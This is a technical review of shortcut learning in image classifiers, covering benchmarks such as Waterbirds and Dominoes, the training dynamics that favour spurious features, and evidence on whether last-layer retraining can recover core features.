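# Core Features and Shortcuts in Pretrained Vision Models, and the Limits of Debiasing by Retraining

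## Shortcuts, core features and how reliance on them is measured

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a property of an image that predicts the label in a classifier's training data without determining it. A core feature is a property that does determine the label. The standard example is a network that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The bird's appearance is the core feature, and the background is a shortcut because most of the training pictures show waterbirds in front of a lake or the sea and landbirds in front of trees. A network could score well on these pictures by using the background alone, but it would then label a gull in a forest a landbird.

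The same problem occurs in medicine. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes networks for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. These networks did much worse on patients without a drain, who include those a diagnosis would help most.

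Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to prevent reliance on shortcuts. It adjusts the network to minimise its average error over the training set. Pictures with misleading backgrounds have little effect on that average because there are few of them and each counts no more than any other picture.

### Features and the weights on them

A network of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, meaning all the layers before the last, turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer weights those numbers and adds them into a score for each class:

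score for class *c* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

Here the *z*'s are the features of the image, while the weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to class *c*. The network predicts the class with the highest score. (The word "feature" does double duty in this field: a core feature is a property of the picture, whereas the extractor's features are numbers, and it takes work to find out which numbers carry information about which property.)

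Suppose the extractor produces only two numbers. The first, *z*₁, is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's. The second, *z*₂, is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The last layer adds them with weights of 1 and 2, and a positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network misclassifies it. If the weights are swapped, it scores 2 − 1 = +1, and the network classifies all four combinations of bird and background correctly without any change to the extractor. Last-layer retraining tries to do this to real networks by keeping the extractor fixed and fitting a new last layer on held-out data.

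Retraining doesn't always work. Suppose the extractor produces a single number, equal to the shape value plus twice the background value. Waterbirds then get 3 on water and −1 on land, while landbirds get 1 on water and −3 on land. No choice of weight and cut-off separates the two kinds of bird. Features are entangled when a single number depends on both the core feature and the shortcut in this way. A real network has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and some may carry information that others lack, so entanglement there is a matter of degree.

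Researchers use a decoding test to find out what information a network's features contain. They freeze the network, collect its features for many images, and fit a linear classifier that predicts some property, such as the type of bird, from those features. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the information is present in a form that a last layer could use. But the test can also succeed on an untrained network. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports that a linear classifier could decode an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network. On images of large letters built out of small ones, it could decode either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. So a high decoding score does not by itself show that training produced the feature, or that the network's own last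 layer uses it.

### Groups and two ways of averaging

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues turned the bird example into a benchmark called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Nearly every later study uses it. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have the matching background. The dataset has four groups, each containing all the examples that share both a label (the kind of bird) and a shortcut value (the kind of background).

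| Group | What the background points to | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | the correct label | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | the wrong label | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | the wrong label | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | the correct label | 1,057 | 22.0% |

An example is aligned when the shortcut points to the correct label, and contradicting when it points to the wrong one. Papers often call contradicting examples "bias-conflicting" or "minority group" examples. The four counts add up to the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report, and their smallest group is also the 56 waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues list the groups starting from waterbirds on water but the sizes starting from landbirds on land, which, taken literally, would make waterbirds the common class. Izmailov and colleagues pair the groups and sizes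 correctly in their appendix.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Mean accuracy averages over examples, so it depends on how the groups are weighted. A classifier that used only the background would get every aligned image right and every contradicting image wrong. Its mean accuracy would be 95% if the groups were weighted by their training sizes, but 50% on the Waterbirds test set, where half of each kind of bird appears on each background. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero with either weighting.

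Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable estimate. To report a mean, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and both 2022 papers do the same. Sagawa and colleagues' network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet, reached a weighted mean accuracy of 97.3%, only about two points above what the background alone would give. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

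Worst-group accuracy can also mislead, because it depends heavily on training time and settings. The 60.0% came from a network that had fitted every training image perfectly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified many new images of the same kind. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after a single pass through the data, mean accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same architecture with different settings and got 98.1% and 74.9%. Across these runs, the mean varies by about four points and the worst group by almost seventy. A repair that raises worst-group accuracy to 85% may therefore be a large improvement or a small one, depending on the standard training it started from.

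An alternative is to train for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the whole network to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses, instead of the average loss over all examples. It requires a group label for every training image, and its results depend on other training settings. A large network can fit its entire training set, at which point the loss is close to zero in every group and there is little left to reduce. After that kind of training, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues got 86.0% by stopping training early.

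### The other test sets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. Gender is the shortcut, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, while 22,880 show blond women. This correlation was not introduced deliberately, and unlike the one in Waterbirds, it is asymmetric. About 98% of the men are not blond, so being male is strong evidence of non-blond hair, but three quarters of the women are not blond either, so being female is only weak evidence of blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues report that standard training reached a mean accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

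Dominoes images consist of two small stacked pictures. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are very easy to tell apart. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the version, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues made the top half agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, and made all groups the same size in the test set. In such group-balanced data, the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Dominoes is useful because the experimenter controls both the strength of the shortcut and the difficulty of the core feature.

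The UrbanCars dataset has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted cars onto town or country backgrounds and added an object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban body types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as pickup trucks. In the training images, the background and object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Two types each of car, background and object make eight groups.

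Worst-group accuracy is a coarse measure here because it mostly reflects the rare cars for which both shortcuts mislead. Li and colleagues instead start from the mean accuracy, with groups weighted as in training, and measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is unusual, and when both are. The separate gaps show whether a repair has reduced reliance on the background while increasing reliance on the object. Reliance can differ from one shortcut to another. In experiments on photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, *MiMu* (2025) found that a model trained with a background shortcut performed worst, while one trained with a watermark shortcut did better.

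### Do shortcuts crowd out core features?

These accuracy figures do not show whether a network that fails encodes the core features. A network that labels the gull in the forest a landbird may have no usable information about the gull, or it may have that information but give it too little weight.

Around 2020 the evidence seemed to favour the first possibility. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature. A feature that needs only one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in several bands. They built datasets in which simple and complex features both predicted the label. One of them, the forerunner of Dominoes,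 stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture of a car or a truck, with each digit always paired with the same vehicle.

To measure reliance, Shah and colleagues randomly shuffled one half of each image across the dataset and left the other half unchanged. The network's performance fell to chance when they shuffled the digits, but its outputs hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles. It had learned to classify by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although the vehicle also predicted the label perfectly. The network may have had no reason to use the vehicle, since the two always indicated the same label in training. But networks also relied on the simple feature in synthetic data where it could support at most 95% accuracy and the complex features could support 100%. This is harder to explain, because using the complex features would have allowed higher accuracy.

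Their shuffling test measures only outputs, however, so it cannot distinguish a missing feature from one with a negligible weight. Hermann and Lampinen tested which features could be decoded from a network's internal layers, using images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training. The same happened to texture when texture and shape both predicted the label. In each case, the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained network was also easier to decode after training. In separate experiments on strings of binary digits, an easy feature could suppress a harder one that predicted the label better. These results are more direct evidence that shortcuts suppress core features, though the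 suppression was partial.

Both studies used artificial data because it is easier to say what the features are in images one has made oneself. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The finding may not carry over to photographs. The most extreme cases also involved features that agreed in every training image, whereas bird and background disagree in 240 Waterbirds training images. These are only 5% of the training set, but a network that ignores the bird is penalized on them during training.

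From 2022 on, Kirichenko and colleagues and then Izmailov and colleagues found that networks with poor worst-group accuracy had often still learned the core feature well. Both groups dispute only how far one can generalise from the earlier experiments.

The two views call for different repairs. If the extractor hasn't learned the core feature, a new last layer can't recover it, and the extractor itself has to change, through different data or a method such as group DRO that trains the whole network. If the extractor has learned the feature but the last layer gives more weight to the shortcut, fitting a new last layer on group-balanced data may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues named this procedure Deep Feature Reweighting. Even on a dataset the size of ImageNet, it takes minutes on a single graphics processor once the features have been computed.

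## How one training run produces both kinds of feature

Standard training repeats a single operation, gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on some training images, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the loss, so training tends to strengthen both the core feature (the bird) and the shortcut (the background), with no step that selects one over the other. Whether the extractor ends up with a usable core feature depends on how fast each feature grows and how much error remains once the faster one has grown.

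### The first steps

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each image influences the weights in proportion to its error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The error is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 0.95 when it is 5%.

An untrained network with two classes gives each label a probability of about one half, so every image pushes on the weights about equally. Aligned images strengthen both features, while contradicting images strengthen the core feature and weaken the shortcut. If λ is the share of aligned images, the net push on the shortcut is λ − (1 − λ) = 2λ − 1, compared with 1 for the core feature. In Waterbirds λ is 0.95, so the push on the background is 90% as large as the push on the bird. The network usually learns the background first even though the bird gets the larger push, because the same push strengthens an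 easy feature more than a hard one.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, turn this comparison into a condition. They give the core feature a strength β_c and the shortcut a strength β_s. At the start of training, the core feature's contribution to the network's score grows at a rate of β_c/2 and the shortcut's at β_s(2λ − 1)/2, so the shortcut grows faster if and only if

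β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c

If the shortcut is strong enough relative to the core feature, the expected loss on contradicting examples at first rises above its starting value, while the loss on aligned examples falls. The shortcut has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at 95% agreement, and five times as strong at 60% agreement.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The network is infinitely wide, so it trains like a much simpler model whose features stay fixed. It has two parts that share no weights, one of which receives only the core feature and the other only the shortcut. The core feature has the same strength in every image, and so does the shortcut. In a second version, Fazla and Hashemi let these strengths vary between images, and some contradicting examples then improve from the first step because their core feature is clear or their shortcut is faint. In both versions, the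 condition covers only the beginning of training. Fazla and Hashemi also deliberately leave "strength" undefined, so nobody can check whether the condition holds for a new dataset.

Their evidence from a real network comes from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Every few passes through the data, they gave the network the full training images of landbirds on land, the birds alone, and the backgrounds alone. The scores for the backgrounds settled much sooner than the scores for the birds. This fits the theory, although the experiment covers only one group, in which bird and background indicate the same label.

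### What remains once the network has learned the shortcut

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how strongly training still pushes a network to learn the core feature once it has learned the shortcut as well as it can and nothing else. Such a network does best by giving probability λ to the label the shortcut indicates. Its error is then 1 − λ on aligned examples and λ on contradicting ones.

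For Waterbirds, that means errors of 0.05 and 0.95, so each contradicting image pulls 19 times as hard as an aligned one. There are also 19 times fewer of them, so the two sets pull equally hard in total: 0.95 × 0.05 on one side and 0.05 × 0.95 on the other. On the shortcut these pulls oppose each other and cancel, so it stops growing. On the core feature they point the same way and add up to 2λ(1 − λ). Without a correlated shortcut the sum would have been 1/2, so the shortcut reduces the push on the core feature to a fraction

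4λ(1 − λ)

of what it would otherwise be.

| Share of aligned examples (λ) | Push that remains on the core feature |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 |

Half of the remaining push on the core feature comes from the contradicting examples. The other half comes from the aligned examples, and it remains only because the contradicting examples keep the network from becoming certain about the aligned ones. Without contradicting examples, the network can become ever more confident in the shortcut, every error shrinks towards zero, and the push on the core feature disappears.

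*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, trained a network on them, and tested it on unmodified photographs. Relying on brightness had limited how well the network learned the other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler case, with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

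Starvation takes time, however. Until the network learns the shortcut, its errors are still large, and training also strengthens the core feature somewhat. This may be why Hermann and Lampinen found that colour suppressed shape only partly, even though both predicted the label perfectly. The network can also still learn the core feature later. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that trains a network, finds the directions in which its weights act most strongly, and trains again while blocking changes along those directions. In a test case with extreme simplicity bias, the later rounds learned the features that the first had missed.

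The push can also fail because a large network can memorise a few contradicting images individually, as Sagawa and colleagues' network seems to have done with the waterbirds on land. Memorisation removes the errors on those images without improving the core feature. The formula doesn't account for memorisation because it describes training on unlimited data.

### Shortcuts and core features as Boolean functions

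To test how difficulty and correlation interact, Qiu and colleagues replaced images with strings of +1s and −1s. Some entries determine the core feature, others determine the shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant. Each feature is a Boolean function, a rule that turns its entries into a single +1 or −1, and the core function's value is the label. With probability λ, they drew a string on which the two functions agree, and otherwise one on which they disagree.

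They used two kinds of function:

- A parity is the product of its entries, so it is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Knowing all the entries but one gives no information about the product, so a network gains nothing by finding some of them. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of entries.
- A staircase adds up *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and so on, and is +1 if the sum is at least zero. The first entry is informative by itself, and each step helps with the next. Learning time grows only polynomially.

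Here, a feature is easy if gradient descent learns it quickly. This is a more direct definition than Shah and colleagues', which counts the straight pieces in a boundary. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases the better model of real tasks because the loss falls in a similar way during training on both.

In most of their experiments, they trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on a constant supply of new strings, so that it could not memorise any. On balanced data, they measured the correlation between the network's answers and the core function, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

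Easier shortcuts delayed the core feature more, as the formula suggests, because the network learns an easy shortcut sooner and the push on the core feature then drops sooner. But even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a λ of about 0.8, above which the training time rose sharply. The formula does not predict this threshold, because its value falls smoothly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut gets the larger initial push only above a certain correlation, and that neurons devoted to a strong shortcut are harder to retrain. Even at λ = 0.99, the network still learned the core function perfectly. With a limited set of strings, however, the shortcut caused a lasting loss of accuracy instead of only a delay, and many runs on parities ended with a low core correlation.

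The two features also ended up in different neurons. Neurons that developed large weights on the shortcut's entries early in training nearly always kept them, and the core feature emerged later in other neurons. Qiu and colleagues prove for an idealised network that, once the rest of the network has reached its final form, training does not move a neuron dominated by the shortcut towards the core entries. A small network may therefore have too few neurons left to learn the core feature.

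### Why the shortcut stays

When λ was high, the shortcut remained decodable and kept its weight in the last layer even after the network had learned a feature that predicts the label perfectly. Adding a penalty on large weights did not change this. The shortcut did fade when λ was about 0.6.

Their explanation uses a network whose score is the sum of a core part of size γ_c and a shortcut part of size γ_s. The two parts add on aligned examples and subtract on contradicting ones, so the loss is

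−λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ converts a score into a probability. As long as γ_c is finite, the network is less than certain of the label, and some weight on the shortcut lowers the average loss.

Solving the formula from Qiu and colleagues shows that the best value of γ_s starts at log(λ/(1 − λ)) when the network has learned nothing about the core feature, and falls towards half that value as γ_c grows without limit. For λ = 0.95, it falls from 2.9 towards about 1.5. Qiu and colleagues write that the best value goes to zero, but the nonzero limit fits their experiments better.

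In a contradicting example, a shortcut score of 1.5 doesn't change the prediction if the core score is 10, but it does if the core score is 1, for instance because the bird is small or half hidden. A network can therefore have learned the core feature well and still misclassify contradicting examples in which that feature is hard to see. Last-layer retraining on balanced data aims to remove the remaining weight on the shortcut, because the best γ_s is zero at λ = 0.5.

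### When the shortcut does not come first

Several debiasing methods look for examples that contradict the shortcut among the errors a network makes early in training. They need a period in which the network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature. A network trained on parities, with a shortcut of four entries and a core feature of ten, went through such a period. It first agreed almost completely with the shortcut and only later learned the core feature.

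Staircases may not provide such a period. Qiu and colleagues' counterexample has a shortcut of 10 steps, a core feature of 14 steps, a λ of 0.9 and 60,000 training strings. The shortcut is easier overall, but the first step of each staircase is a single entry that, by their definitions, has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label. The network therefore starts to learn both staircases at once, and its early errors include both contradicting examples and examples that are merely hard.

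Each method's score was the number of contradicting examples it found, divided by the number of examples that were flagged, contradicting, or both. No method reached 0.5 at any point in training. Using the flagged examples then lowered the core correlation, which was 0.56 after standard training and 0.76 after training on balanced data, but between −0.31 and 0.28 after the four debiasing methods.

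They built a visual counterpart from Dominoes, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks, normally the hard half of a Dominoes image, as the shortcut. The results were similar, with 0.375 for standard training and at most 0.15 for the debiasing methods. This problem doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks because their shortcuts are much easier than their core features. Fazla and Hashemi also rely on a first network that is meant to learn only the shortcut, but their condition shows that this isn't reasonable when the core feature and the shortcut are close in strength.

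### Does the core feature always catch up?

Qiu and colleagues analyze each phase of training separately, assuming that the previous phase ended as it did in the experiments. They therefore do not prove that one training run produces both kinds of feature. They single out the separation of the two sets of neurons as particularly hard to prove.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses how a two-layer network learns when the core feature is a parity of two entries (XOR) and the shortcut is linear, the easiest kind of feature. In this model, the shortcut competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it. This result is more pessimistic than Qiu and colleagues' experiments, in which the core feature won even at λ = 0.99. It also matters for last-layer retraining, which assumes that the network has learned both features. According to the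 XOR paper, that assumption still lacked a theoretical justification, so for now the case for it rests on experiments.

### Step size and noise

The outcome also depends on training settings unrelated to the data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Higher rates made networks rely more on core features and less on shortcuts. This held for parities, several artificial image sets including Colored MNIST (handwritten digits whose colour is the shortcut), and CelebA and Waterbirds, where the researchers used a pretrained transformer. Raising the learning rate worked at least as well as changing the batch size, the momentum or the penalty on large weights.

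In the proposed mechanism, the network classifies by the shortcut early in training. Large steps make its weights and scores grow quickly, so its predictions soon become very confident, including on the examples it gets wrong because they contradict the shortcut. Cross-entropy loss is high for confident errors and close to zero for confident correct predictions. The few contradicting examples therefore dominate the loss, as if they carried extra weight.

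In the earlier calculation, with λ = 0.95, aligned and contradicting examples pull equally hard when the shortcut's score is 2.9. If large steps carry the score to twice that value, the contradicting examples together pull 19 times as hard as the aligned ones, and the shortcut shrinks. Barsbey and colleagues argue that with small steps the network never overshoots, so it can keep its shortcut while it memorises the contradicting examples.

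Barsbey and colleagues found that, across training runs, accuracy on balanced test data correlated very strongly with the largest share of the loss that examples contradicting the shortcut reached during training. This supports their account, but something else about high learning rates could produce both, and they themselves call the account "far from an end-to-end" explanation. Higher rates also help only up to a point, because training breaks down when the rate is too high. The benefit does extend beyond toy data. Networks trained on ImageNet at higher rates relied less on backgrounds, although nobody had planted a shortcut there.

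Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a related conclusion about batch size in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They treat each training example as a player with two possible strategies, pushing the weights towards the core feature or towards the shortcut. A player's payoff is the fall in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. A strategy's payoff rises as more players follow it, so there are two stable outcomes, one for each feature.

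Early in training, most players follow the shortcut. If every update uses the whole training set, core players are always in the minority, and under the model's conditions all players end up following the shortcut. If updates use small random batches, a batch sometimes contains many core players, and they do well in it. In the model, this is enough for the core strategy to take over in the long run. Noise in the images favours the shortcut, because it can obscure the core feature and because the network can memorise the noise to fit examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

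The model assumes that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, which Qiu and colleagues observed but could not prove. It also assumes one feature of each kind, and it only approximates training in batches. The test was small, using a fully connected network on Colored MNIST with colour matching the label in 90% of images. After full-batch training, the pulls of individual images still separated by colour, and after training in batches of 128 they separated by digit. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128, but the test data had the same colour correlation as the training set, so these figures are little evidence of performance on contradicting examples. The change in the pulls is better evidence, but it comes from one simple dataset.

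### From bit strings to photographs

In the Boolean data, the core feature and the shortcut occupy different entries by construction. This separation isn't guaranteed in photographs, so the finding that most needs checking there is that the two are represented by separate sets of neurons. Qiu and colleagues fitted one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, then counted the features that received a substantial weight.

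| Dataset | Used for the core feature | Used for the shortcut | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

They take the small overlaps as a sign of two separate subnetworks, but the overlap of six on Waterbirds is no smaller than chance. The ResNet-50 they used there passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and two random selections of 135 and 72 would have about five in common. The counts do show that predicting the bird and predicting the background do not depend on the same few features, which is encouraging for last-layer retraining. But they don't show that training separates the two, and they don't rule out entanglement, since a feature can respond to both properties even if only one of the new layers uses it.

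The timing applies less well to these benchmarks, because researchers rarely train networks for them from scratch. When Qiu and colleagues started from random weights, the results on Dominoes were much like those on the Boolean data, but on Waterbirds the network failed to learn the core feature at all. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the core feature was often highly decodable from the outset, and neither the difficulty of the shortcut nor the strength of its correlation made much difference. In the standard Waterbirds experiment, then, the network probably learned most of what a waterbird looks like from pretraining, not from the 240 contradicting images.

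## Evidence that core features survive in biased networks

A network that labels waterbirds on land as landbirds may still contain the information needed to recognise them. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on three versions of the Waterbirds training set, in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They made the 100% version by discarding every image whose background didn't match the bird. They then tested the networks on normal images and on the same birds against plain grey. For reference, they also trained a fourth network only on birds against grey.

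| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without backgrounds, the groups differ only in the kind of bird, so the last column gives accuracy on the kind the network recognises less well. The network trained without contradicting images misclassified most of its worst group when the background was present. On grey backgrounds, it reached 94.0%, less than a percentage point below the network trained on balanced data. All these networks started from ImageNet weights, so the result shows that training on fully biased data leaves bird features usable, but it doesn't show that such training can create them.

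The network in the last row saw no link between backgrounds and labels in its Waterbirds training, yet its worst-group accuracy on normal images was only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on the 95% version. Some errors on normal images may therefore come from confusing scenery rather than a learned association between water and waterbirds. The two networks may also fail for different reasons, since only one was trained on scenery.

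Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the shortcut. When bird and background were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. Backgrounds are therefore not inherently shortcuts, since the network relied just as heavily on the bird when the bird was misleading.

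A similar gap appears when nobody has edited the training photographs to create a bias. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer on top of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using ordinary photographs from nine broad classes. The model classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds and 86% on randomly chosen backgrounds.

### Why removing the background changes the answer

To see how one network can produce such different results, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the scores it gave to a full image, to the bird alone and to the background alone. They found that

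score(bird on background) ≈ score(bird) + score

and called this logit additivity, a logit being a class score before the network converts it into a probability. The evidence is a set of scatter plots for a network trained on Waterbirds.

Additivity explains the results in the table. In the two-number example from the start, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1. If a grey background contributes roughly nothing, the same bird scores about 1 and the network classifies it correctly, even though the network has the same information about the bird in both cases.

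Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the network computes the two kinds of feature almost independently and adds them in the last layer. The scores are consistent with this, but entangled features would produce the same scores. For example, one extractor outputs a single number, the shape value plus twice the background value. Its scores are perfectly additive and it classifies every bird on grey correctly, but no new last layer can separate the two values. Testing whether a last layer can separate bird from background requires images that contain both.

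### Decoding the core feature

The decoding test does this when the linear classifier is fitted to group-balanced data, because it then has to use the core feature. If the classifier had only the single entangled number, it could get at most three of the four groups right, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the test on Dominoes, where the top half of each image is an easy 0 or 1 and the bottom half determines the label. They trained small ResNet-20 networks from random weights, so pretraining could not have helped. They first tried blacking out the top half, much like the grey backgrounds, but a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty half as a 1. Decoding avoids this problem because it leaves the images intact.

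When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the core feature was highly decodable in all three versions of Dominoes, with accuracy close to that of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. When it matched in every image, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The decoder still reached 99% accuracy when the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, and it also did well on coats and dresses. It largely failed on cars and trucks, the hardest of the three core features.

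Features learned for one purpose can be useful for another, so these figures need a control. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top halves of the images, so that the core feature never appeared in training, and then fitted the decoder on complete images. The decoder's accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks, compared with 50% for guessing.

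At 100% correlation, the biased networks beat this control only on 7s and 9s. For coats and dresses, the features a network learns from telling 0s from 1s were already good enough, so the high decoding accuracy is no evidence that the biased network learned anything about clothes. At 95% and 99%, the biased networks beat the control in all three versions. This is the best evidence that biased training from scratch teaches a network the core feature, even when only one image in a hundred contradicts the correlation.

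In an experiment on coloured digits, decodability declined as contradicting images became rarer. Each of the five classes was a pair of digits that usually appeared in a particular colour. A small network trained without this correlation reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| Training images in which colour matches the class | Worst-group accuracy of the network itself | Worst-group accuracy of the decoder |
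|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The network's own accuracy collapses long before the decoder's does. But without a transfer control for these digits, it's unclear how much of the 77.3% in the last row came from the training.

These results conflict less with the earlier work on suppressed features than they seem to. Hermann and Lampinen found suppression in images of coloured shapes when two features predicted the label equally well. When they trained networks on images in which one feature determined the label and a second matched it at most 90% of the time, training always made the first feature easier to decode than in the untrained network. In both sets of experiments, therefore, a fully predictive core feature survives a shortcut that is sometimes wrong.

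Their binary strings are the exception. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but networks already preferred an easy feature that agreed 80% of the time. Once a network had stopped relying on the hard feature, a linear decoder could no longer recover it reliably, and non-linear decoders did little better. The setting was harsher than Waterbirds, with only 256 training strings and no feature that fully determined the label. The result still shows that a network can lose a useful feature so thoroughly that a new last layer could not reliably use it.

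### Shape in networks that classify by texture

To test networks trained on ordinary photographs, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When shown a cat with an elephant's skin, people answer "cat", but standard networks classify the image as an elephant. Texture resembles a shortcut here, but the parallel is loose because an animal's skin is also a real clue to what it is.

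In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether texture-biased networks still encode shape. Their ResNet-50 classified these images by texture 44.9% of the time and by shape 15.7% of the time. A linear classifier fitted to the network's frozen features from before the final pooling step identified the shape in 66.2% of images and the texture in 80.9%. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be correct 6.25% of the time. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was even easier to decode than texture (77.9% against 65.6%).

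The gap between 15.7% and 66.2% overstates how much shape information the network left unused. The classifier was fitted to conflicting images and had only 16 classes to choose from, whereas the network had learned 1,000 classes from ordinary photographs. Shape also became harder to decode closer to the output, in AlexNet's fully connected layers and after the ResNet's pooling step, which averages each feature over the whole image. Last-layer retraining uses only what remains after pooling, so it can't use everything a decoder finds earlier in the network.

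Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many features in a ResNet-50 encode shape and how many encode texture. They repainted photographs with different textures to get pairs of images that shared only a shape or only a texture. A feature carries information about shape if its values correlate across pairs that share a shape. They added up the correlations for shape and for texture and converted the totals into shares of the network's 2,048 features, which gave 349 for shape, 692 for texture and the rest for everything else.

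The absolute numbers mean little, because the same method found 276 shape features in a BagNet that can only use image patches 9 pixels wide and therefore cannot recognise the outline of a whole object. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the counts depend on the method's settings and rely on comparisons between networks instead. For instance, training on repainted images raised the shape count to 536 and lowered the texture count to 477. But the shares must add up to 2,048, so the method cannot identify features that respond to both shape and texture, which is necessary for detecting entanglement.

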